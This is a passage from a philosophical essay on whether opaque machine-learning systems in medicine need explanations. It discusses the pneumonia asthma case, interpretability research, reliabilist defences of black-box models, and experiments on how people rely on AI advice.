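More test records of the same kind would not have exposed the problem, because they too would have come from hospitals that gave asthma patients intensive care. A model would have scored better on them by predicting that these patients would survive. The unrepaired model would even be right for some purposes. In the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls it a good model for health insurers, who presumably want to predict deaths under the care patients will actually receive.

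A better test might also have revealed the problem. A trial in which the model decided whom to admit would have measured the right thing, but asthma patients might have died in it. A safer test would have been to give the network the same patient's record twice, once with asthma and once without, and compare the two predicted risks. The team could have done this without looking inside the network, but they would have had to suspect asthma first or try every feature and combination of features. The records described each patient by 46 features, which can form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 triples, while the test set had 4,352 patients. With the readable program, the team did not have to guess, because they could read the rule and ask the doctors about it.

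In 2015, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to one of the old datasets. Its graphs show how each feature, and some pairs of features, change the predicted risk. The asthma effect appeared again, along with similar effects for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which they suspected had the same cause. The heart-rate graph looked so odd that they checked the data and found that 91 per cent of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, apparently because zero stood for "normal". The model was also slightly more accurate than the two less readable methods they tried, so in this case they could see what the model had learned without giving up accuracy.

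Duede's claim about test results therefore holds, as long as it keeps the words "by themselves". In the asthma case, the missing evidence was knowledge of how hospitals had treated the patients in the records, and defenders of opaque systems can ask for that too. Computational reliabilists, who hold that signs of reliability can justify belief in an algorithm's results without examining its inner workings, count expert knowledge among those signs.

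### Thermometers and telescopes

Scientific instruments have a physical process behind them as well as a record of reliability. A Geiger counter contains a gas in a strong electric field. When radiation knocks an electron loose from an atom, the field speeds it up so that it knocks loose others, and this avalanche produces a pulse of current. This has to happen if the voltage is high enough, and the user doesn't need to know why. Galileo kept improving his telescopes although nobody at the time could properly explain refraction, and alchemists used litmus centuries before chemists had the concept of pH. Duede thinks they were justified in trusting these tools because they had good reason to believe that an unbroken physical process connected the instrument to what it measured, and because they had found its limits by testing.

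He denies that a neural network has such a connection. Electrons move through the computer, but someone could in principle do the same calculation on paper, and whether the answer is right depends on the function the network has learned.

This contrast is less sharp than it looks. When a network classifies a photograph of a mole, light from the mole reaches a sensor and the sensor's signal determines the output, so that process is unbroken too. Duede could reply that its last stage is a calculation nobody understands, but early thermometers also had a stage that nobody understood. Their makers marked the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the distance between them evenly. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer agreed at both marks but differed by several degrees in the middle, much like two models that agree on every test record and disagree elsewhere. No theory of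 heat could show which was right. In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault made progress by testing thermometers of the same type against one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers still agreed.

An instrument's physical connection to what it measured did not make its readings reliable outside the tested range either. On an expedition to Siberia in the 1730s, the naturalist Johann Georg Gmelin recorded about −120 °F (−84 °C) with a mercury thermometer. Mercury shrinks when it freezes, at −39 °C, but Gmelin did not believe it could freeze.

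Testing still gave better grounds for trusting the mercury thermometer than it gives for trusting a network, mainly because a thermometer's only input is temperature. About a hundred readings cover every degree from freezing to boiling, and since mercury expands smoothly, a reading between two tested points cannot be far wrong. The maker can print the tested range on the case. By contrast, a black-and-white image of only 100 by 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible values, a number with over 3,000 digits. Networks also do not always respond smoothly, and researchers have often changed a network's answer by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. Trusting a network with a new image requires a reason to think the image resembles the tested ones in the features that affect the network's answer, and usually nobody knows which features those are. A network with two or three inputs would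 be much more like a thermometer, so the small share of possible inputs that tests can cover is a bigger problem than the missing physical connection.

### Simulations and experts

Duede next compares networks with computer simulations. Humphreys had argued that simulations needed new philosophy, partly because no human can check the whole computation. Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss replied that simulations raise few new problems, and Duede mostly agrees with them. For example, physicists cannot solve the equations of a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) exactly, so a computer works out the motion in small time steps. A physicist cannot check every step, but she knows where the equations come from, why the method approximates a solution and how small the steps have to be. With a network, she knows the procedure (multiply, add, pass on) but not what principle about moles or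 sepsis the procedure applies, so she cannot say where that principle would stop holding.

Many real simulations are messier than a double pendulum. Climate models contain ad hoc fixes, and *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) argues that simulations of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, are opaque in Humphreys's sense. Scientists trust such programs partly because of their record of matching observations. But climate models also contain the conservation of energy and the physics of fluids, which give scientists some reason to trust their predictions about a warmer world from which nobody has data. Deep learning also has theory behind it, mostly from statistics and the mathematics of approximation and optimisation, as *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. That theory is about how networks can fit data, and it doesn't identify what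 a particular network has learned about sepsis.

The remaining comparison is with human experts. A physicist may believe a theorem because a respected mathematician proved it and other mathematicians reviewed the proof. Duede thinks this is fine, but only because the chain of trust ends with someone who has evaluated the proof itself. He is willing to suppose that a network has reasons for its outputs. Even so, nobody can evaluate them, and the chain has no end. (Whether an AI output counts as testimony at all is a separate dispute.)

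This argument works better for mathematics than for perception. An experienced radiologist may recognise a tumour at a glance but be unable to say how. Her hospital relies on her training, exams and past results, which are evidence that she is reliable, not her reasons for this diagnosis. Still, she can point to the shadow on the scan, and a colleague can look at it and disagree. Software can also highlight a shadow for a colleague to look at, but the highlighting often comes from a separate method that estimates which pixels mattered to the network, and the estimate may be wrong.

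Even if each comparison fails, people may not need a wholly new kind of justification, because they could combine several familiar ones. Duede acknowledges that many instruments mix physical and theoretical processes. A hospital could rely on a sepsis model because it has done well at several sites, doctors understand its inputs, and staff check each alert against the patient. Duede also accepts that opacity does not matter where someone can verify the output independently. If a network proposes a new molecule, a chemist can make it and see whether it works.

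### How far researchers have opened neural networks

Part of Duede's argument depends on the state of interpretability research, which studies how networks work internally. As he describes it, researchers hope that a network contains an algorithm people could understand if they found it, but in 2022 he saw no good reason to believe this. Methods at the time were mostly local, meaning they dealt with one output at a time. LIME, which Creel discusses, fits a simple model to a network's behaviour around a single input and lists the few factors that mattered most, such as "sneeze" and "headache" for a diagnosis of flu. The network itself does not produce this list, and the list for one patient may not apply to the next.

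For small networks, there is now good reason to believe it. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, took apart a small network that had learned to add modulo 113, where numbers start again at 0 after 112, much as hours do on a clock. They found that it turns numbers into angles. Take θ = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. To add a and b, the network computes the sines and cosines of θa and θb and combines them using

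cos θ(a + b) = cos θa cos θb − sin θa sin θb

and the matching formula for the sine. It then gives every possible answer c a score that rises with cos θ(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the correct sum. Several values of k together make the correct answer stand out. When the researchers removed the values of k that this account names, the network failed, and removing the others did no harm. This is functional transparency, and it explains why the network can do sums that were not in its training data.

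In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) then trained similar networks on the same kind of task and found that some had learned a different algorithm. Both kinds of network can add perfectly, so testing their answers would not distinguish them.

Large language models are much harder to explain. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic, responded to short prompts. A single unit in such a network often responds to many unrelated things, so they trained a second network to represent the model's activity as "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. When a prompt called for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California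 ones, the model answered Sacramento.

Another prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and abnormal liver tests, and asked what other symptom to check for. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active in the model although the prompt did not mention it. The model then suggested disturbed vision, a sign of pre-eclampsia. A doctor could use this information because she can judge whether it is sensible to suspect pre-eclampsia.

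But the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts tested. Anthropic also said that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and that analysing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human effort. Other laboratories have had mixed results. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that features from a related method were worse at detecting harmful requests than a much simpler statistical classifier. That December, the team said it would put less effort into complete reverse engineering and more into problems where it could measure progress. At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues trained small language models with nearly all their weights set to zero (*Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, 2025). They could then identify the few connections that perform a task such as closing a quotation with the right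 kind of mark. Such models take far more computation to train than ordinary ones of the same ability.

In July 2026, *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* still described neural networks as lacking interpretability. According to the paper, it is often unclear whether a network's behaviour comes from individual neurons, interactions between layers, the training process or the data. The paper also observes that the success of ever larger models has reduced the need for explanation, which may be one reason understanding has lagged behind performance.

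This research undermines Duede's claim that there was no good reason to expect an understandable algorithm inside a network, since some small networks contain one. It does not yet overturn his conclusion about large models. To trust a large model as physicists trust a simulation, people would need to know its general rules and when they hold, and an explanation of how it handled one prompt provides neither. Asking the model to explain itself does not help, because its answer is another output of the same process. Duede did expect that experiments on networks themselves might provide a new kind of justification, and replacing Texas with California is such an experiment.

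The pneumonia team wanted to see whatever the network had learned that a doctor would find strange, including patterns nobody had thought to look for. They did not need the network's complete algorithm for this, but tracing one prompt at a time is not well suited to it, because someone has to think of each prompt.

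## Reliability as sufficient: the case against requiring explanation

The researchers who rejected neural networks for pneumonia patients gave up accuracy for a model they could read. Several philosophers think that such choices can cost lives. They accept that nobody can explain most of a large network's outputs, but argue that people may use the network anyway if it works well enough. Their reasons differ, but together they make one argument:

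1. People may use a source that is reliable enough for their purpose.
2. They can show that it is reliable without explaining its individual outputs.
3. An explanation adds nothing they need that reliability and other checks do not supply.
4. Requiring explanations makes systems less accurate, which harms people.

If premises 1 to 3 are true, explanations are unnecessary, and if premise 4 is also true, requiring them is harmful. But if premise 3 is false, someone has to weigh the benefits of explanations against their drawbacks.

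Some writers hold a stronger version of premise 1. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, think that if AI systems come to surpass doctors in accuracy, reliability and knowledge, doctors will have a prima facie obligation to bring their verdicts into line with the systems' verdicts. (A prima facie obligation is one that stronger considerations can outweigh.)

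### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

In 2019 the American philosopher Alex John London defended opaque AI by comparing it with the rest of medicine. As Buijsman recounts, London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that lithium has stabilised patients' moods for decades, though its mechanism is still uncertain.

London adds that a plausible theory can mislead doctors. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the nearby lymph nodes. They could explain each operation, because they believed that the disease spread outwards step by step and that taking more tissue would stop it coming back. In randomised trials from the 1970s onwards, women who had less tissue removed lived just as long.

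According to London, medicine's causal knowledge is often so incomplete that putting explainability ahead of accuracy harms patients, for example by leaving diseases undiagnosed. He proposes testing AI systems much as drugs are tested, and restricting each to the tasks it has done well on. He can therefore answer the asthma rule by pointing out that nobody had tested the pneumonia model for deciding whom to admit, so it should not have been used for that, whether or not people could understand how it worked.

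Buijsman objects that not knowing how a drug works is different from not knowing the reasons for a decision. A doctor who cannot say how lithium works can still say that she prescribes it because trials have shown that it helps patients with these symptoms, and her colleagues can assess that reason. An AI system that diagnoses patients does part of the doctor's job, so he thinks the better comparison is with an MRI scanner, whose workings engineers can explain in detail. But a doctor who follows a well-tested model has the same kind of reason as the doctor who prescribes lithium, because the model has usually been right about similar patients. She may not know, however, which facts about the patient support the diagnosis.

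The comparison with drugs sets a high standard of evidence. A randomised trial measures what happens to patients when doctors use the drug, whereas most evidence about medical AI comes from old records. One exception is a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 105,000 women (Hernström and colleagues, 2025). In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores and two read those with the highest. With the software, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44 per cent fewer readings. The researchers did not have to explain any of the scores to show this, so for this use the trial is good evidence for premise 2.

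### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilism, a theory of knowledge, offers a reason why an AI system's good results should justify believing its next output. In its simplest form, it holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight can be justified in believing that a bus is coming without knowing any optics.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply a version of this theory, computational reliabilism, to medical AI. They imagine a program, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. If the program is reliable, hospital staff are justified in believing that a dose it recommends is right, even if nobody can follow the calculation. Their theory "makes no attempts to solve" opacity.

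Staff still need some way to tell that dose-AI is reliable. Durán and Jongsma take four indicators from earlier work by Durán and Nico Formanek on computer simulations:

- Verification and validation. Verification compares a program's results with known solutions, and validation compares them with experimental data. For dose-AI, these could be doses that pharmacists have worked out by hand and drug levels measured in patients' blood.
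- Robustness analysis, which tests whether a result reflects the core of the model or only a quirk of how someone built it. If a tiny change in a kidney reading doubled the dose, staff would have reason to worry.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations of the methods used.
- Expert knowledge, meaning the judgement of people who know the field. Durán and Jongsma give this the most weight in medicine, partly because a system's reliability can vary between hospitals.

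*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) treats a high test score as only part of reliability. It sorts the indicators of reliability into three types: technical performance, scientific practice (including how developers build concepts and theories into the program), and the social process by which communities test, debate and accept or reject the program's results.

The role of transparency is less clear. Durán and Jongsma maintain that computational reliabilism does not require transparency, but they also call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. A published reply, *Transparent AI* (2021), likewise reports that they consider it necessary. If it were, premise 3 would be false. The rest of Durán and Jongsma's article makes more sense if transparency is one useful indicator among several.

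People who think reliability is enough also argue that explanation tools cannot do what people want from them. Suppose a hospital has an opaque program A that classifies moles and buys a second program, P, that colours the parts of each image that mattered to A. Doctors need a reason to believe that P describes A correctly. If they get it from a third program, they need a reason to believe that one too. Durán and Pozzi (2025) argue in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* that the doctors must either keep adding programs until they reach one that people can check for themselves, or take one of the programs on trust.

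Buijsman replies that explanation tools are often simple enough to understand, and some correctly describe part of what A does. For example, a counterfactual explanation might be that A would have classified the mole as harmless if the mole had been smaller. Anyone can check this by changing the size and running A again.

This argument is also hard for reliabilists to use. If a reliable source is enough to justify belief, a reliable P justifies beliefs about A even if nobody can see how P works. Engineers can test P by training a model to follow a rule they have chosen and checking whether P finds it. The argument therefore counts against untested explanation tools, but reliabilists would not accept an untested A either. The argument does not apply to a model that people can read directly, as Caruana and colleagues read their graphs of pneumonia risk.

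### The criminality classifier

In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to distinguish convicted criminals from other people using photographs of their faces. Durán puts its accuracy at about 95 per cent. If reliability just meant test accuracy, premise 1 would seem to allow the police to use it.

Suppose the network, which identifies criminals from photographs, is right about 95 per cent of criminals and 95 per cent of everyone else, and that one man in a hundred is a criminal. Out of 10,000 men, it flags 95 of the 100 criminals and 495 of the 9,900 others, so about five out of six men it flags are innocent. The test of the network was also doubtful, because the criminals' photographs came from the police and the others from the internet. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who teach a course on misleading uses of data, suggested that the network had learned to detect slight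 smiles.

Durán's deeper objection would stand even if the photographs had been comparable. The network's accuracy came almost entirely from matching facial traits in one set of photographs to those in another. Its developers built in no concept or theory of criminality, and no scientific debate followed. The network had a good indicator of technical performance, but he thinks this was the wrong type of indicator for a claim about criminality. The right type would have linked the network to what is known about the social, economic and psychological sources of crime.

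London might be uneasy about this, because it lets people use theory to overrule a record of results, as happened in breast surgery. A rule that every instrument needs a supporting theory would also have excluded litmus and early telescopes. It seems more reasonable to let experts reject a system when they have evidence that its inputs cannot carry the information it is meant to find, and to rely on tests when they have no theory. Doctors did not know how lithium worked, but they had no good evidence that it could not work. Even this weaker rule requires someone to consider why faces might or might not reveal criminality, which is a question about explanation.

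Durán has described the same network differently elsewhere. Durán and Pozzi write that it "can be deemed reliable" because its predictions are accurate, but that nobody should trust it, since sentencing people by the shape of their noses would violate their rights. That objection is moral, whereas Durán's own paper from the same year gives a judge a reason not to believe the output, which is more useful to a defender of premise 1.

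### Errors that barely change the statistics

Humphreys, whose definition of opacity most philosophers use, argued against premise 2 in a 2020 talk. He said that a system's success rate has to be weighed against the severity of its errors. If an error is bad enough, he argued, people should stop treating the system as a source of knowledge, even if its success rate has hardly changed.

Durán illustrates the problem with the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its navigation software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked. The software stored a value for the rocket's horizontal velocity as a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the value exceeded this limit, the software failed, and the rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. One failure after so many successes would barely have lowered the software's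 success rate.

It may seem odd that a single error should count for so much, but an error can reveal how a system works as well as how often it fails. Suppose a network classifies pictures of huskies and wolves. Its testers are 90 per cent sure that it has learned to recognise the animals, but there is a 10 per cent chance that it has only learned that wolves appear on snow. It then calls a husky on snow a wolf. Assume that a network that recognises the animals would make this mistake 1 per cent of the time, and one that detects snow 90 per cent of the time. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the network recognises the animals is now

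(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.09.

The testers' confidence should fall from 90 per cent to 9 per cent, even if this was the first mistake in 10,000 pictures and the success rate has only fallen to 99.99 per cent. (The example assumes that the record included few or no huskies on snow, since a long record with many of them would have ruled out the snow theory beforehand.) A reliabilist can accept all this, because the mistake is evidence of how the network will do on future pictures. But someone has to suggest what the network might have learned before the testers can do the calculation.

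Durán agrees that Humphreys has found a real problem, and offers four ways to decide whether to keep relying on a system after such an error. Users should first rerun the system under similar conditions. If the error does not recur, it may have been bad luck, such as a hardware fault. If conditions have changed, as when people began wearing masks in front of face-recognition cameras, users should suspend their trust until the old conditions return or someone adapts the system. If a better indicator of reliability becomes available and undermines their belief in the output, they must adopt it. If an indicator was missing, the relevant community should debate the output and may overrule the earlier assessment.

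Running a neural network again won't help much. Once trained, it normally gives the same output for the same input, so most of its errors recur. Ariane 5 had a similar problem in flight, when its two identical navigation units failed for the same reason. Durán notes that formal verification, a mathematical check of the code, would have caught the fault. But that check needs a precise statement of what the code should do, and nobody has one for recognising wolves or sepsis.

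Suspending trust works if somebody notices the change. Masks are easy to notice, but a new treatment policy at a hospital may not be. In Durán's example of a missing indicator, NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids, flagged a woman named Kathryn as a likely drug misuser because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Durán thinks doctors should have checked her medical history, and that they need to do so only in critical cases. But a doctor who did not know that the score included those prescriptions might not have known what to look for. An explanation of that one score would have been the quickest way to correct the error, so the case also counts against premise 3.

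Durán suspects that Humphreys demands more certainty than any theory of knowledge can offer. He mentions a BenevolentAI system that proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. The drug helped, but it can make some patients more vulnerable to other viruses. Durán does not think this makes the system unreliable. He is right, but the example does not show that a system can make a serious error and still be reliable, because a side effect of the drug does not make the proposal wrong. Durán does not claim that his conditions cover every case, and he describes the last of them as a partial return to a "human-centric epistemology".

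### Krishnan's three needs

Maya Krishnan (2020) defends premise 3 by asking whether something else would serve the purposes for which people want explanations. Buijsman sets out her answers and challenges each one.

The first purpose of explanation that Krishnan considers is justification, and like Durán and Jongsma she argues that a reliable process can provide it. Buijsman objects that people also want to know whether a particular output is a good one. Software can detect that a patient is unlike those in the training records, but it cannot determine whether the model handled that patient's case sensibly. An explanation might show this to a reader who knows the field. He adds that whether people spot more mistakes this way is partly an empirical question.

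Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), who developed the explanation method LIME, tested this with the huskies and wolves. They deliberately trained a bad classifier that relied on snow, and showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 students who knew some machine learning. At first, ten students trusted it. After they saw which parts of each picture the classifier had used, only three did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible factor rose from 12 to 25. The explanations clearly helped, though this was a small study of an obvious flaw, and nearly half of the students had thought of snow without them.

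Krishnan's second purpose is preventing discrimination. She argues that people can do this by examining training data and comparing outcomes between groups. A well-known study from 2019 supports her. Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients' health records with their scores from a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. They found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, because the program predicted costs and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. To find this, the researchers needed to know what the program predicted, but not how it calculated each score.

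Such comparisons are less helpful to one person who suspects discrimination. Durán and Pozzi describe a method by Datta, Sen and Zick that changes a model's inputs to measure how much each one influences the output. In their example, a model classified Mr X, a 23-year-old from Vietnam, as having a low income although he had $14,000 in capital gains and only 2.1 per cent of people with gains above $10,000 had low incomes. The method showed that his marital status, family relationship and education had mattered most, rather than his ethnicity or country of origin. He could not have learned this from group statistics. Krishnan can allow for such cases, since she accepts interpretability as "one tool among many" against discrimination.

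The third purpose is combining a model's output with human judgement. For this, Krishnan thinks it is enough to know which features the person and the model each use, without following the model's calculation. If a doctor and a model rely on different signs of a disease, their agreement is stronger evidence than either diagnosis alone. Suppose half of the patients have the disease, the doctor is right 80 per cent of the time, the model is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. When both say that a patient has the disease, the odds are 0.8 × 0.9 to 0.2 × 0.1, or 36 to 1, which is a probability of about 97 per cent. If both rely on the same sign, their agreement adds much less.

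Cases where the model and the doctor disagree are harder. When the model's answer is yes and the doctor's is no, the same figures give odds of 9 to 4 in the model's favour. The doctor is therefore right in almost a third of these cases, but the figures do not show which ones. Buijsman observes that two doctors who disagreed would ask for each other's reasons, especially if they had looked at the same signs and weighed them differently.

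Scott Robbins has another argument for premise 3. He argues that an explanation only helps someone who knows which considerations are acceptable, and that people who know this could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. Buijsman replies, as he does about cats and driving, that people can judge what they cannot write rules for. The pneumonia doctors could see that the asthma rule was dangerous, but that did not mean they could have written a complete set of rules for predicting who would die.

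### What a reliability record explains

A simpler objection to premise 3 is that the indicators of reliability are themselves an explanation of the institutional kind. Buijsman makes a similar point when he says that a doctor can cite trials as her reason for prescribing a drug.

Defenders can concede this and restate premise 3 more narrowly: people do not need a mechanistic explanation of individual outputs if they have a good institutional explanation. That is probably what most of them meant. But then whoever deploys the system, such as a hospital, has to collect the evidence, keep it, and update it when the software or the patients change. The Post Office failed to do this for Capture. The narrower premise also leaves Kathryn's problem unsolved, because her doctor would not have learned about the pets from evidence that NarxCare works for most patients.

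### Whether readable models are less accurate

The best-known critic of Premise 4 is Cynthia Rudin, an American computer scientist. In 2019 she argued that for high-stakes decisions, people should use models they can understand instead of attaching explanation tools to opaque ones. If a simple model used to explain a complex one always agrees with it, the complex model is unnecessary. If the two agree only 90 per cent of the time, the explanation is wrong for one output in ten.

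Rudin also denied that readable models must be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. She and her colleagues found a short rule that was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida. The rule predicts a new arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences.

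Underspecification supports Rudin's case for interpretable models, because if many different models do equally well on the same data, there is a fair chance that one of them is simple, though finding it may take a lot of work. Durán and Jongsma question whether restricting developers to interpretable models would defeat the purpose of using AI.

The evidence for a trade-off between accuracy and explainability is mixed. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman 2026) cites four studies from 2020 to 2022 that found no clear trade-off. One of them, by Bell and colleagues, measured explainability by how well people could predict a model's outputs and identify its most important input. People sometimes understood the supposedly opaque models as well as the supposedly readable ones. This casts some doubt on premise 4. It also casts some doubt on Rudin's position, because it suggests that a model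 can have a simple structure without being easy for people to use.

*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared opaque methods with additive models on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. An additive model draws a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, much like the model that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. But in the same year, Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables. On real tables of up to 10,000 rows, it was more accurate on average than the tree-based methods that had long performed best. Many hospital datasets are that small, so opaque models may be gaining an advantage on the kind of data for which Rudin's case was strongest.

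Premise 4 is more convincing for images and text. Nobody has a short rule for reading mammograms, and OpenAI's readable language models are expensive to train. A hospital that insisted on a fully readable model for breast screening would probably have to accept a worse model.

But premise 4 also includes the claim that the loss of accuracy harms people, and this is not always true. Requiring explanations does not reduce accuracy if developers can comply by adding a tool like LIME, which leaves the model unchanged. A model with a higher test score can also produce worse results for patients, as the pneumonia networks might have. And when a person makes the final decision, the outcome depends on how that person uses the model's output.

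### Believing an output and being allowed to act on it

Of these defenders, Durán and Jongsma are the clearest that their argument mainly concerns belief. They think reliability can justify a doctor in believing an algorithm's output, but call it "necessary but not sufficient" for acting on that output. In their example, an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, because an infection could kill the baby. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become infected. Both groups believe the algorithm and put safety first, so a more reliable algorithm would not settle their disagreement. An explanation of the risk score might not settle it either, because the doctors disagree about which danger to accept.

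Buijsman nevertheless counts them among those who accept the use of reliable systems in high-risk settings. That overstates their view, since they deny that reliability justifies every use. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of their arguments compelling but begin the reply with this distinction between justified belief and justified action.

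London's argument is about using opaque systems, so he also needs a reason why their individual outputs are justified. Buijsman suggests that defenders of opaque AI implicitly rely on what the philosopher John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice. A criminal trial sometimes convicts an innocent person, but the procedure is just if it reaches the right verdict often enough, and a verdict is justified if the court followed the procedure. By analogy, a hospital may act on an opaque model's outputs if doing so leads to good results often enough. The analogy is imperfect, because a trial also lets the accused hear the evidence and answer it. On Rawls's account, such practices matter because they make verdicts more accurate, but a defendant might think they matter for other reasons too.

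For the radiologist who sorts her scans by sepsis score, the gap between belief and action is small. She reads every scan anyway, so a wrong score means a delay for some patients. She may use the scores if the hospital has tested the sorting on its own patients and someone watches for changes and strange errors. These checks are enough for premises 1 and 2. Premise 3 also holds for her if it means only that she doesn't need an explanation of each score. When the system fails, whoever maintains it may still need to know how it works. Premise 4 makes little difference, because if she doesn't need explanations, she has no reason to give up accuracy for them.

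## Reliance: what people do with accurate outputs they cannot check

On the ward, patients' health depends on what the doctor does about an alert, and her decisions may be better or worse than the model's scores. Buijsman bases his 2026 reply to the defenders of opaque AI on this difference. He grants, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter, but objects that a system's accuracy does not determine the outcome when a person makes the final decision. The system's accuracy would carry over to people's decisions only if they showed appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. He argues that people find this hard when they get only an answer, and that explanations would make it easier.

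His argument therefore depends on the claims that people often waste or misuse accurate outputs and that explanations would help. The evidence is much better for the first claim than for the second.

### How much of a system's accuracy gets through

Suppose a person has to choose between two answers, such as "genuine" and "fake". She is right with probability h, the system is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. She answers first and then sees the system's answer. When the two differ, she switches to the system's answer with probability s. The probability that her final answer is right is

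h + s(1 − h)a − sh(1 − a) = h + s(a − h).

The second term on the left is what she gains by giving up wrong answers, and the third is what she loses by giving up right ones. If she is right 60 per cent of the time, the system is right 86 per cent of the time and she switches to its answer in 30 per cent of disagreements, her accuracy rises to 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.26, or about 68 per cent. She makes up about 8 of the 26 points by which the system was better.

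| She switches in | Final accuracy, system right 86% of the time | Final accuracy, system right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| no disagreements | 60% | 60% |
| 30% of disagreements | 68% | 57% |
| 60% of disagreements | 76% | 54% |
| 90% of disagreements | 83% | 51% |
| all disagreements | 86% | 50% |

The last column shows the danger of switching often. If a good system deteriorates and a user who has learned to accept nearly everything from it does not notice, she does worse than she would alone.

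A person who switches to the system's answer equally often whether it is right or wrong can never be more accurate than the better of the two. To do that, she has to switch more often when the system is right. If she did so perfectly, she would reach 94 per cent, missing only the cases that both got wrong. But the system is right in about four out of five of their disagreements, so she has to be good at telling its mistakes from her own. If she caught all its mistakes in those disagreements but rejected a quarter of its correct answers, she would reach 85.8 per cent, slightly below the system alone.

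### Fake hotel reviews

The figures of 60 and 86 per cent are close to those for a common research task, telling genuine hotel reviews from invented ones. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) cites an earlier study in which people working alone got at most 62 per cent right and a simple model about 87 per cent.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, gave 200 people sixteen such reviews each. Participants classified a review, saw a model's answer and could then change their own. They earned a bonus of 12 cents for every correct decision. Half saw only the model's answer, while the others also saw the words that LIME picked out as having influenced it most.

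Buijsman reports that participants without explanations were right 55.5 per cent of the time on their own and 53.9 per cent with the model's help, and attributes the lack of improvement to their reluctance to follow a much more accurate system. Both figures are correct, but the system was less accurate than the participants on the reviews they saw. It was 86 per cent accurate overall but only 50 per cent accurate on these reviews, because Schemmer and colleagues chose eight that it classified correctly and eight that it got wrong, to study reactions to good and bad advice. With h = 0.555, a = 0.5 and s = 0.3, the formula gives about 54 per cent, so the participants lost a little accuracy by following the system even some of the time.

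The experiment supports Buijsman in a different way. When participants were wrong and the model was right, they switched 30 per cent of the time. When they were right and the model was wrong, they switched 28 per cent of the time. They could hardly tell good advice from bad. If people switched at these rates on ordinary reviews, the model would raise someone from 60 per cent to about 68 per cent, as in the example above. (The participants did not know how accurate the model was, so their caution was not unreasonable.)

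People who saw the highlighted words accepted correct advice more often, in 39 per cent of cases, and gave in to wrong advice about as often as the other group. Their accuracy rose by 2.5 points after they saw the advice, while the other group's fell by 1.6 points. The explanations therefore helped, but only a little. At these rates, the person who starts at 60 per cent would end at about 71 per cent on ordinary reviews, still 15 points below the model.

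### Recruiters and consultants

Knowing a system's accuracy does not solve the problem. In a 2019 experiment by Yin and colleagues, which Buijsman describes, people agreed with a model 81 per cent of the time when told it was 95 per cent accurate, and 75 per cent when told it was 60 per cent accurate.

Too much accuracy could be harmful if it makes people stop paying attention. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* starts from a model of effort. Suppose that checking a job application always reveals the right decision, but takes effort equal to a fifth of what a right decision is worth to the recruiter. If her AI system is right 75 per cent of the time, she has a one-in-four chance of error if she doesn't check, so she checks and gets every decision right. If the system is right 85 per cent of the time, checking is no longer worth the effort, so she relies on the system and is right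 only 85 per cent of the time.

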